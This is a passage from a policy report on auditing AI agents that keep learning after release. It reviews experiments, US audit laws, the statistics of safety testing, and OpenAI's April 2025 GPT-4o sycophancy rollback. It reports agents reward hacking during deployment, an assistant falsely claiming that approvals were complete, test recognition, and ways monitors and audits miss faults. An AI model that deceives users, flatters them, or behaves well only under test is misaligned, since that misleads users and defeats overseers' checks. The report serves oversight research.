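Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment, because the agent repeats whatever earned high ratings even when doing so harms the user or the business. The comparison isolates the effect of memory well. But the researchers wrote the memories themselves and built a misleading pattern into them, so the experiment measures how models respond to such a pattern, not how often an agent would acquire one in ordinary use.

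### New tools and workflows

The evidence on tools is less useful for measuring drift. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first wrote a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking a compressed archive, and was then given a similar job with a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The researchers report no comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task, so it is unclear how much of the risk came from reusing the tool.

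In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time, though an explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%. This weakness is serious, but an audit before release could have found it.

The workflow experiment compared the same system before and after a change. AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to arrange an agent's steps, ran for 20 rounds to improve performance on programming exercises. The resulting workflow generated three answers independently and then chose among them. Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, even when a vaguer one would have been safer. None of the new steps looks dangerous on its own, so an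 auditor would have to test the complete agent to find the problem.

Shao and colleagues tried a remedy for each of these declines:

| Remedy | What they measured | Before learning | After learning | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra safety training | Safe answers, smallest Absolute-Zero model | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Instruction to treat memories as references | SE-Agent's refusals of malware requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
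| The same instruction | Unsafe responses in the 40 written cases | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Safety instruction for the step that chooses an answer | AFlow's refusals of malware requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The safety training recovered about 70% of what was lost, although the loss was small. The added instructions recovered only about a quarter. They require almost no resources and are worth using, but an operator could not rely on them to return an agent to the behaviour that evaluators approved.

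### SEABench and the search for delayed failures

In *SEABENCH*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) give the same tests to an agent that has learned and to a copy that has not. They do this to try to establish whether a particular failure came from something the agent learned, which a worse average after learning does not show. Each agent is the personal assistant of a fictional user, with 89 linked files covering areas such as email, calendars, health and finances. Its weights stay fixed, and in any one run it may change only its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools and skills.

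The benchmark has 48 sequences, each with five learning tasks and five safety tests. In the learning tasks, the assistant is under ordinary pressure from a user who wants fuller, faster or more consistent work. It receives feedback and can try up to three times. The researchers then switch learning off and run the safety tests, in which a habit the assistant has learned may be inappropriate. For example, one assistant had written itself a rule to assume that the standard limits on delegated authority apply to requests that need approval. When the user later asked for an email to a vendor about a pending record, it produced a document in which it claimed that internal approvals were complete and that finance and legal had cleared the matter.

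The assistants that had learned completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. But they failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanged copies failed none.

That zero results from how the researchers chose the tests. They first kept only tests that an unchanged assistant passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the changed assistant failed and the unchanged one passed. Das and colleagues compare the method to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures. It can show that such failures exist, but the 43.9% figure does not estimate how often they would happen in normal use.

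A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the search produced. In that comparison, the changed assistants failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24.3%). Only the changed assistant failed in 514 cases, and only the unchanged one in 242. In the other 78% of cases, learning made no difference to whether the assistant passed. Agents' results vary from run to run, so chance probably explains some of the differences in both directions. This comparison probably still exaggerates the harm, because the search targeted failures by the changed assistant.

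Some of the failures are also debatable. In one test, a user named Alice asks the assistant to write to a friend that she may be late for dinner, and explicitly asks it to include complete insurance numbers and banking details. A careful assistant would probably question the request, but the changed assistant was following its user's instructions when it included them.

Failures were most common after changes to tools and skills, at 55.8%, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

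Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and blocks a response if a risk remains in the final plan. With the model Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to memory or standing instructions, but only 54.8% after changes to tools, because the fault may lie in the tool's code and never appear in the reasoning. An outside auditor may not be able to use such a monitor, as the researchers could not analyse Grok 4.3 this way because its raw reasoning is encrypted.

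### How far the results carry

None of these experiments followed a commercial product with real users, and the agents learned from short histories. SEABench's assistants learned from five tasks, and the longest runs by Zhao and colleagues lasted about 800 steps. Cursor's Tab handles more requests than that every second. More experience might make an agent worse, as it did in those longer runs, or a wider variety of users might correct bad habits that an agent picks up from a small sample.

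Commercial operators can also add safeguards that the experiments lacked. In Snowflake's demonstration, an employee approved the new rule before the sales agent could use it. A reviewer might well have rejected the instruction to assume that approvals were in place. Such a review would help less with AFlow's new workflow, which looked harmless.

Another limitation is that Shao and colleagues mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, some of them small. SEABench includes newer ones, and failure rates on it ranged from 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna to 60.8% for Kimi K2.5. The search adapted the tests to each model separately, so the ranking is uncertain and may not show that some models learn more safely than others.

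Different research groups found that harmless experience can reduce safety in many models, including some whose weights never changed. The size of the effect is less well established, so an operator could not use these percentages to predict how quickly its own system will drift.

### Gradual and abrupt change

Shao and colleagues tracked safety over time in two of their experiments. In one, they ran Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps, tested the model's safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually. In the other, a simulated customer service agent stored its experiences over 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated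 refunds with high ratings.

There is good reason to expect this contrast, since a training step usually changes the weights only slightly, while a stored experience can have its full effect the first time the agent retrieves it. But the evidence for it is thin. The researchers plotted the training results as a smoothed curve, which would hide a sudden drop. In the memory experiment, one changed answer out of ten moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, so even modest changes look abrupt.

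In the paper's appendix, the simulated customer who rates the agent is instructed to give a high score only if a sales representative lies about a drone. These instructions don't match the story about refunds, so the customer service runs may have used different ones. If those also rewarded bad conduct, the collapse was due more to the experiment's design than to ordinary use.

In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, agents with growing memories were tested every 20 steps. Their safety fell within the first few tests, then levelled off without recovering. Changes to weights can also reach users abruptly. Cursor releases many training steps together as one new version of Composer, so a decline that was gradual in training would reach users all at once.

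The pattern of decline affects how often the system needs an audit. If safety falls by r percentage points with each update and the operator can tolerate a loss of d points, an audit every d/r updates is enough. With a loss of 0.05 points per update and a limit of 2 points, the operator needs an audit every 40 updates, or about every eight days at Composer's maximum pace. Regular audits suit gradual change, provided that auditors have measured the rate of decline and compare each result with a fixed starting point.

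Such a calculation doesn't work for an abrupt change. If the change is equally likely to happen at any time between two audits, it will go undetected for half the interval on average, or six months with annual audits and three and a half days with weekly ones. The audit must also include enough test queries to find the fault. If a fault affects one request in twenty, ten random queries will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The auditor would need 59 queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

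To catch abrupt changes, it makes more sense to test whenever the agent's state changes than on a fixed schedule. Shao and colleagues recommend running automatic safety tests on every part an agent has modified before that part goes live, keeping a log, and having a way to return to an earlier state. Testing every change in full could be expensive. At 59 test queries per memory, a single instance of an assistant that stored 100 memories a day would need 5,900 queries daily. An operator might run a few tests on each new memory and reserve the full set for new tools and standing instructions, which can affect many later tasks.

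These tests have to run on the agent with the new memory in place. A record that a customer received a refund and gave a high rating is true and looks harmless, but it causes a problem only when the agent consults it while serving a customer who never asked for one.

Regular audits would still be needed to catch slow drift and faults that the smaller tests miss. The early decline that Zhao and colleagues observed is a reason to schedule several audits soon after an agent starts learning and to space them out only if its behaviour settles. The same may apply after a repair, since Chen and colleagues found little research on whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

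## Recurring independent audits in law and in proposals for frontier AI

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, and a bill in Congress would require reports on some of them at least every six months. The auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety rules. They do not have to test whether a model still behaves as it did at its last evaluation. A developer that follows its rules could therefore pass its audit even if a model's behaviour has changed as it learned after release.

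### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires audits only of developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. California and New York have similar safety laws, but neither requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

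The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a framework, its own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and regularly send the state a summary of any risks from using its models internally. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to apply the rules. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a note by the law firm Cooley, describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended.

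The Act does not require the auditor to run the model. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every major release for its ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor would check that the developer ran the tests and acted on the results, but would not have to repeat the tests or find out whether the model would still pass. The subject matter is also limited to catastrophic risks, which are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A coding model that gradually began to write insecure code would usually fall outside this definition, as would a customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds.

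The Act could still help to govern a system that keeps learning. Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. If a developer promised to retest its model after every hundred updates, the auditor would have to check each year that it had done so. But the developer writes this rule itself, so it could set a lax one and easily comply with it.

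The Illinois General Assembly also counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so training after release could bring a model under the Act. Counting this training answers only part of Wilf-Townsend's objection to compute thresholds, because a model may gain important abilities from a small amount of further training.

### The FRONTIER Act bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

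Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. This verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, which is harder than judging whether the developer follows them. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no method for weighing the benefits against the risk.

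The verifier would report at least every six months, and more often if it judged that the risks required it. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. The verifier would also have to file a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new information, new capabilities or material changes to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. This may be the bill's most useful provision for a system that learns, because an approval would not automatically stand until the next scheduled report. But the seven days start only when the verifier reaches that conclusion, so the provision would achieve little unless the verifier monitored the model closely.

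The bill does not prescribe a behavioural test, but some testing seems likely, because a verifier could hardly judge whether safeguards were adequate without trying to defeat them. The bill gives verifiers access to a developer's systems, staff and unredacted records, and licence applicants would have to describe the benchmarks and methods they planned to use. The amount and frequency of testing would depend on regulations that the Commerce Department has yet to write.

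The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart", but the proposal also includes emergency powers. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

None of this is law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed Illinois SB 315 among the laws the clause targeted. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that would let more protective state laws stand, but Broadband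 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on frontier model safety, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under a divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). If Congress does require an equivalent audit, developers may not need two, because Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law at least as strict as its own.

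Federal policy currently relies on companies' promises. In September, the heads of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that includes assessments by internal and external auditors, but the accord is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. One may have read documents that the company selected, while the other has inspected the company's computers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

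- **AAL-1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company. This is the best that current practice achieves.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more access to non-public information and less reason to rely on the company's statements. It also considers risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with fewer untested assumptions and a fuller examination of systems, processes and risks.
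- **AAL-4** is continuous, and the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible at present.

Only the highest level is continuous by design, but a system that keeps learning could be tested often without it. Frequent testing is much easier than proving that a developer has hidden nothing. An auditor could send test prompts to a public service every day without special access. The results would be up to date, although the auditor would still have to trust the company on other matters, such as whether the public service matches what the company uses internally.

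Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as models, software and users change. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. For a learning system, the finding could name the snapshot the auditor tested and remain valid for later versions only while their failure rate stays within two percentage points of that snapshot's. No existing audit law makes findings lapse in this way. The Illinois report describes how the developer behaved during a past period and has no expiry date.

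Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they may benefit from greater demand for audits. This is a reason to want evidence from places that already require such audits, though it doesn't make the levels less useful.

### Yearly bias audits in New York City

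In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

This audit examines outputs. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates

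impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

A prescribed formula has the advantage of fixing in advance which definition an audit uses. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica reported that it produced more false positives for Black defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated across racial groups. The two sides were applying different definitions of fairness to the same data. Vadlamani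 and colleagues point out that definitions of safety are vaguer still, so an auditor asked whether a model is "still safe" could face a similar dispute that is harder to settle.

The formula did not ensure that audits took place. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had visibly complied, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and they need not explain why a tool falls outside it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a situation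 Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The New York State Comptroller's later review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), suggests that the regulator had difficulty too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. Few job applicants can tell that software has rejected them, so the small number of complaints is a poor indication of how many employers complied.

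Illinois's law avoids some of these weaknesses. It covers developers based on their computing power and revenue, and there will be few enough for officials to identify them all. Each developer must send its redacted audit report to the state, even if no one has complained. But developers still decide when a model has been "substantially modified", which matters most for a system that changes a little every day. This discretion resembles the kind that made New York's law so hard to enforce.

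Local Law 144 also shows that a yearly test can establish little about a tool that keeps changing. A hiring tool that passed in January and began learning from recruiters' choices in February could legally stay in use until the following January based on the original result.

### Fixed dates and triggers

Fixed dates let developers budget for audits and auditors plan their staffing, and they let outsiders inspect a system without anyone first having to show that something has gone wrong. The main disadvantage is that an abrupt change goes unseen for six months on average with annual audits, and for three months with the FRONTIER bill's six-monthly reports.

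Audits triggered by an event, such as a new release, can shorten the delay. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works this way. Signatories should have outside evaluators test each new frontier model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model before release. That is reasonable for a model released twice a year, but far too slow for one like Cursor's Composer, which can change every five hours.

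Somebody also has to decide which changes count as substantial modifications. The U.S. House of Representatives bill describes these as significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or allowing a new kind of fine-tuning. Turning on continual learning would probably qualify, but the thousands of small updates that followed might not, since each would be minor on its own.

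A trigger based on measurement deals with this problem. The auditor keeps a snapshot of the last fully examined state, tests the running system against it at short intervals, and repeats the full audit when behaviour has changed by more than a set amount. Because the reference stays fixed between full audits, small changes that add up to more than this amount also trigger a new one. Vadlamani and colleagues propose a similar statistical approach, which would express fairness or safety as a measurable limit and continuously estimate the risk that a deployed system exceeds it, allowing for noisy and incomplete data.

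A developer that sets both the tests and the threshold could pick tests that rarely detect anything. An auditor could instead choose the tests and have the developer run them automatically, with occasional independent repeats to check the results.

Even a well-run trigger detects only changes that its tests measure, so auditors still need to look for other problems on fixed dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic examinations of things that change slowly (such as a company's governance and safety culture), reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automatic monitoring of whatever changes quickly.

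### Sample sizes and false alarms

A trigger needs enough data to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a model failed 1% of safety prompts at its last full audit, and the auditor wants to know if the rate has risen to 3%. If the auditor tests only 100 prompts and raises an alarm at three or more failures, an unchanged model would cause a false alarm about 8% of the time, and a model whose failure rate had risen to 3% would go undetected about 42% of the time.

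The usual formula for the number of prompts needed per version is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value z₁ depends on the significance level, which is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a change that is real. For 5% significance and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. This gives

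n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 765.

The auditor would need about 765 prompts for the new version and the same number for the reference. If it had already tested the reference on a very large sample, each new version would need fewer than half as many, which is a practical reason to examine one snapshot thoroughly and keep it. The formula assumes the prompts are independent, so 765 variations on a few themes would give less information than 765 independent prompts.

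Power also affects how long a change goes undetected. An annual audit with 80% power misses one real change in five, and the system then goes uncorrected for another year. This raises the average delay from the six months expected with perfect detection to nine. Weekly tests of the same quality would reduce it to about five days and use around 40,000 prompts a year. That is affordable for short questions but could be expensive for a coding agent that works on each task for an hour.

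Rare failures are much harder to measure. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 78,000 prompts per version. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER bill address catastrophes that should be rarer still. For such risks, auditors do better to examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards resist attack than to count failures in ordinary use.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A developer that released 1,750 versions a year, roughly Composer's maximum, and tested each one at the 5% significance level would get about 88 false alarms even if behaviour never changed. Around half would be apparent improvements, leaving about 44 false reports of deterioration, or nearly one a week. Testing several behaviours separately would add more. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week may stop taking alarms seriously.

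One way to reduce false alarms is to demand stronger evidence, but keeping the chance of even one in a year to about 5% would take around 2,460 prompts per version, or 4.3 million a year. The auditor would need fewer prompts if it instead repeated the comparison with new ones whenever a test indicated deterioration. This would add little to the total and leave about one of the 44 false reports. Both tests would detect a real rise only 64% of the time, but if the fault persisted in later versions, the tests on those could also catch it.

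### Learning from tests, recognising them and leaking them

Statistics cannot correct for a system that behaves differently in audits than in ordinary use. Testing a copy of a snapshot with learning switched off prevents the deployed system from learning directly from the audit. But if the copy runs on the developer's servers, the prompts may remain in logs that later become training data. The auditor should require the developer to exclude the prompts from training, and could check compliance by including a few invented facts in them. If the deployed system later knew those facts, some of the test material must have reached it.

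A system could also behave well only when it detects a test. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that reduced emissions during tests. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI system might learn the habit from experience, as the imaginary CodeBot did. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in systems that learn after release. Cassano's remark that models sometimes detect Cursor's simulated environments is an anecdote, but it is reason enough to test for the behaviour.

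Auditors can make their tests harder to recognise by building them from real requests, with users' consent and identifying details removed. They can also present the same task in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. A large gap between the failure rates would show that the task's appearance affects the system's behaviour. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that appearance has no effect, because the system might have recognised both forms as tests.

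The most realistic method is to mix unannounced test prompts into live traffic, but a learning system can then learn from them. Testing a snapshot avoids this but is somewhat less realistic, because the copy has no real users and usually no access to working tools. An auditor might test mostly on snapshots and use a small number of live prompts, never repeated, to check whether the live system gives similar results.

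Illinois law would not necessarily require a developer to tell the state about a model that deceived its auditors. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to evade monitoring only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Tests can also leak by accident, as when material from Cursor's own benchmark entered Grok 4.5's training data. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing new prompts for each audit, and can keep the results comparable by also running those prompts on the saved reference snapshot.

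An auditor must also keep the test prompts from the developer's staff, who could otherwise train the model to pass. This is difficult when the developer controls the servers. The Illinois law allows a developer to insist that auditors work on its premises and to restrict what they copy or take away, but gives auditors no right to conceal their tests. The auditor could ask for a computing environment that the developer cannot inspect, although the developer would want assurance that its weights were safe there. If the product is on public sale, the auditor can test it through ordinary customer accounts.

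### Auditing separate instances

If each customer's copy learns separately, there may be no single model to audit. Testing 10,000 copies with 765 prompts each would take 7.65 million prompts, and each result would apply only to one copy on the day it was tested.

Random sampling reduces the work considerably. If 1% of instances have developed a serious fault, a random sample of 298 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99²⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05. The sample size needed is nearly the same for 10,000 instances as for ten million. Testing each sampled instance with 765 prompts would take about 228,000 prompts in total. The auditor would still have to recognise the fault when testing a faulty instance, and the sample would probably miss a fault that affected only one instance in 10,000.

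Random sampling also gives every instance equal weight. It would make sense to test more heavily the instances that have changed most since the last examination and those used in medicine, in finance or with children. The operator could identify the most changed instances from update records, without reading anyone's conversations. An auditor that found a fault could search the other instances for the same lesson or memory.

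Copying a customer's instance may expose private material in its memory. The operator could run the tests itself and give the auditor only the scores, but the auditor would then have to trust the operator. The operator could instead require customers who use a system that learns to consent to testing, though a hospital or law firm might reasonably refuse.

None of the American audit provisions addresses models that keep learning after release. The laws refer to a developer's "frontier models" and are written as if the developer can describe each one. A company could comply fully by auditing the procedures for its base model, even if most customers were using copies that had since learned to behave differently.

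### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The law bars either party from having a financial interest in the other, and a developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must also publish how the auditor handles conflicts of interest. But an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason not to upset its client, and the law does not prevent a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one. A small market would increase this pressure, because losing one of a few very large clients could ruin an auditing firm.

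Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments for audits, because governments may lack the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. Their suggestions for private auditors include disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before staff may move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. For instance, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors.

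They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For a learning system, such a body could repeat some of the auditor's tests on the same saved snapshot and compare the results. If the developer had deleted the snapshot, the comparison would not be fair, because the running system might have changed since the original audit.

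The FRONTIER bill puts more pressure on verifiers than the Illinois law puts on auditors. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without that protection. However, it would mean that verifiers' honesty depended mainly on the risk of losing their licence, and the developer would still choose which verifier to hire.

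## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 and the limits of restoring an earlier state

When an audit or a wave of complaints exposes a harmful change, the quickest remedy is often a rollback. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had led GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. Restoring the previous version took about a day. But GPT-4o did not learn between releases, and a system that does would be harder to restore.

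### Five days in April

The timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage and feedback, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that day that recent updates had made it "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to CTV News. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

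Sycophancy in a model means telling users what they want to hear. The updated GPT-4o praised people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It reassured users who said they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement that VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

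### How several improvements produced a worse model

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users. The April update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

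A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the total rewards are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once w exceeds about 0.29. Suppose w starts at 0.10 and two proposed changes would each add 0.15. Either change alone raises w to 0.25, where the frank answer still scores higher, so a developer that tested each change separately would see no problem. Both together raise w to 0.40, and training begins to favour flattery.

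Research from outside OpenAI gives reason to suspect the user ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models, which predict which answers people will prefer, often favoured convincing sycophantic responses over more accurate ones. But OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

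### Why the tests passed the update

Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

The A/B tests also favoured the update, because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. These tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward used the same kind of ratings, so the tests were poorly suited to showing that the reward was at fault. A short test also could not show how weeks of agreement affect a user. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

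The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against favourable test results, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong. An outside auditor who saw only the test results would probably have made the same mistake, so auditors should also have access to testers' comments and managers' reasons for overruling them.

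OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over problems with deception or personality even when the metrics look good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update properly, because it had expected the change to be subtle.

### Why GPT-4o was comparatively easy to restore

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, about one every ten weeks, and the model was frozen between them. The company therefore had a single earlier version to restore, which the public had already used for weeks. Restoring it removed the improvements in the April update, but the model had learned nothing afterwards that would be lost.

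Even this rollback may not have fully restored the earlier state. OpenAI does not say whether it also withdrew Sunday's changes to the system prompt. If it left them in place, the older model ran with instructions written to restrain the newer one, a combination that may never have been tested. OpenAI also found that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. It does not mention removing memories saved while the faulty version was running.

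A rollback also brings back the earlier version's faults. OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced, a modest claim. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fully addressing it would require substantial changes in how developers train models.

### What a snapshot has to contain

For a system that learns, each part of a snapshot guards against a different problem:

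| Part | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model and any trained add-ons | Habits learned in training remain |
| Memory | Stored entries and the index for searching them | The old model receives newer memories |
| Instructions | The system prompt, user settings and any rules the agent wrote for itself | The old model follows instructions meant for its successor |
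| Tools and workflow | Code, written procedures, permissions and the order of steps | A faulty tool stays in use, or the old model calls one that no longer exists |
| Settings | Filters, randomness, retrieval limits and software versions | The same model gives different answers |
| Training state | The reward, the training program's internal values and its place in the data | The system works but learns differently from then on |

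The last row matters only if the restored system will keep learning. If a bad reward caused the fault, a system that returns to its earlier weights but keeps training on the same reward would probably develop the fault again.

All the parts must also come from the same moment. Combining weights saved at noon with memories saved at 6 p.m. produces a system that never existed before and that nobody has tested.

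Tools for taking complete snapshots are still immature. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents a version-control system for agent memory and reports that existing approaches cannot automatically restore the whole memory to an earlier state after an update. Some developer kits can undo entries in the history of one session, but not in long-term memory. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context together with its working environment, and describes other tools that recover files and running programs. Operators of systems that learn in both weights and memory would have to coordinate tools like these with saved checkpoints.

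### Restoring only part of the state

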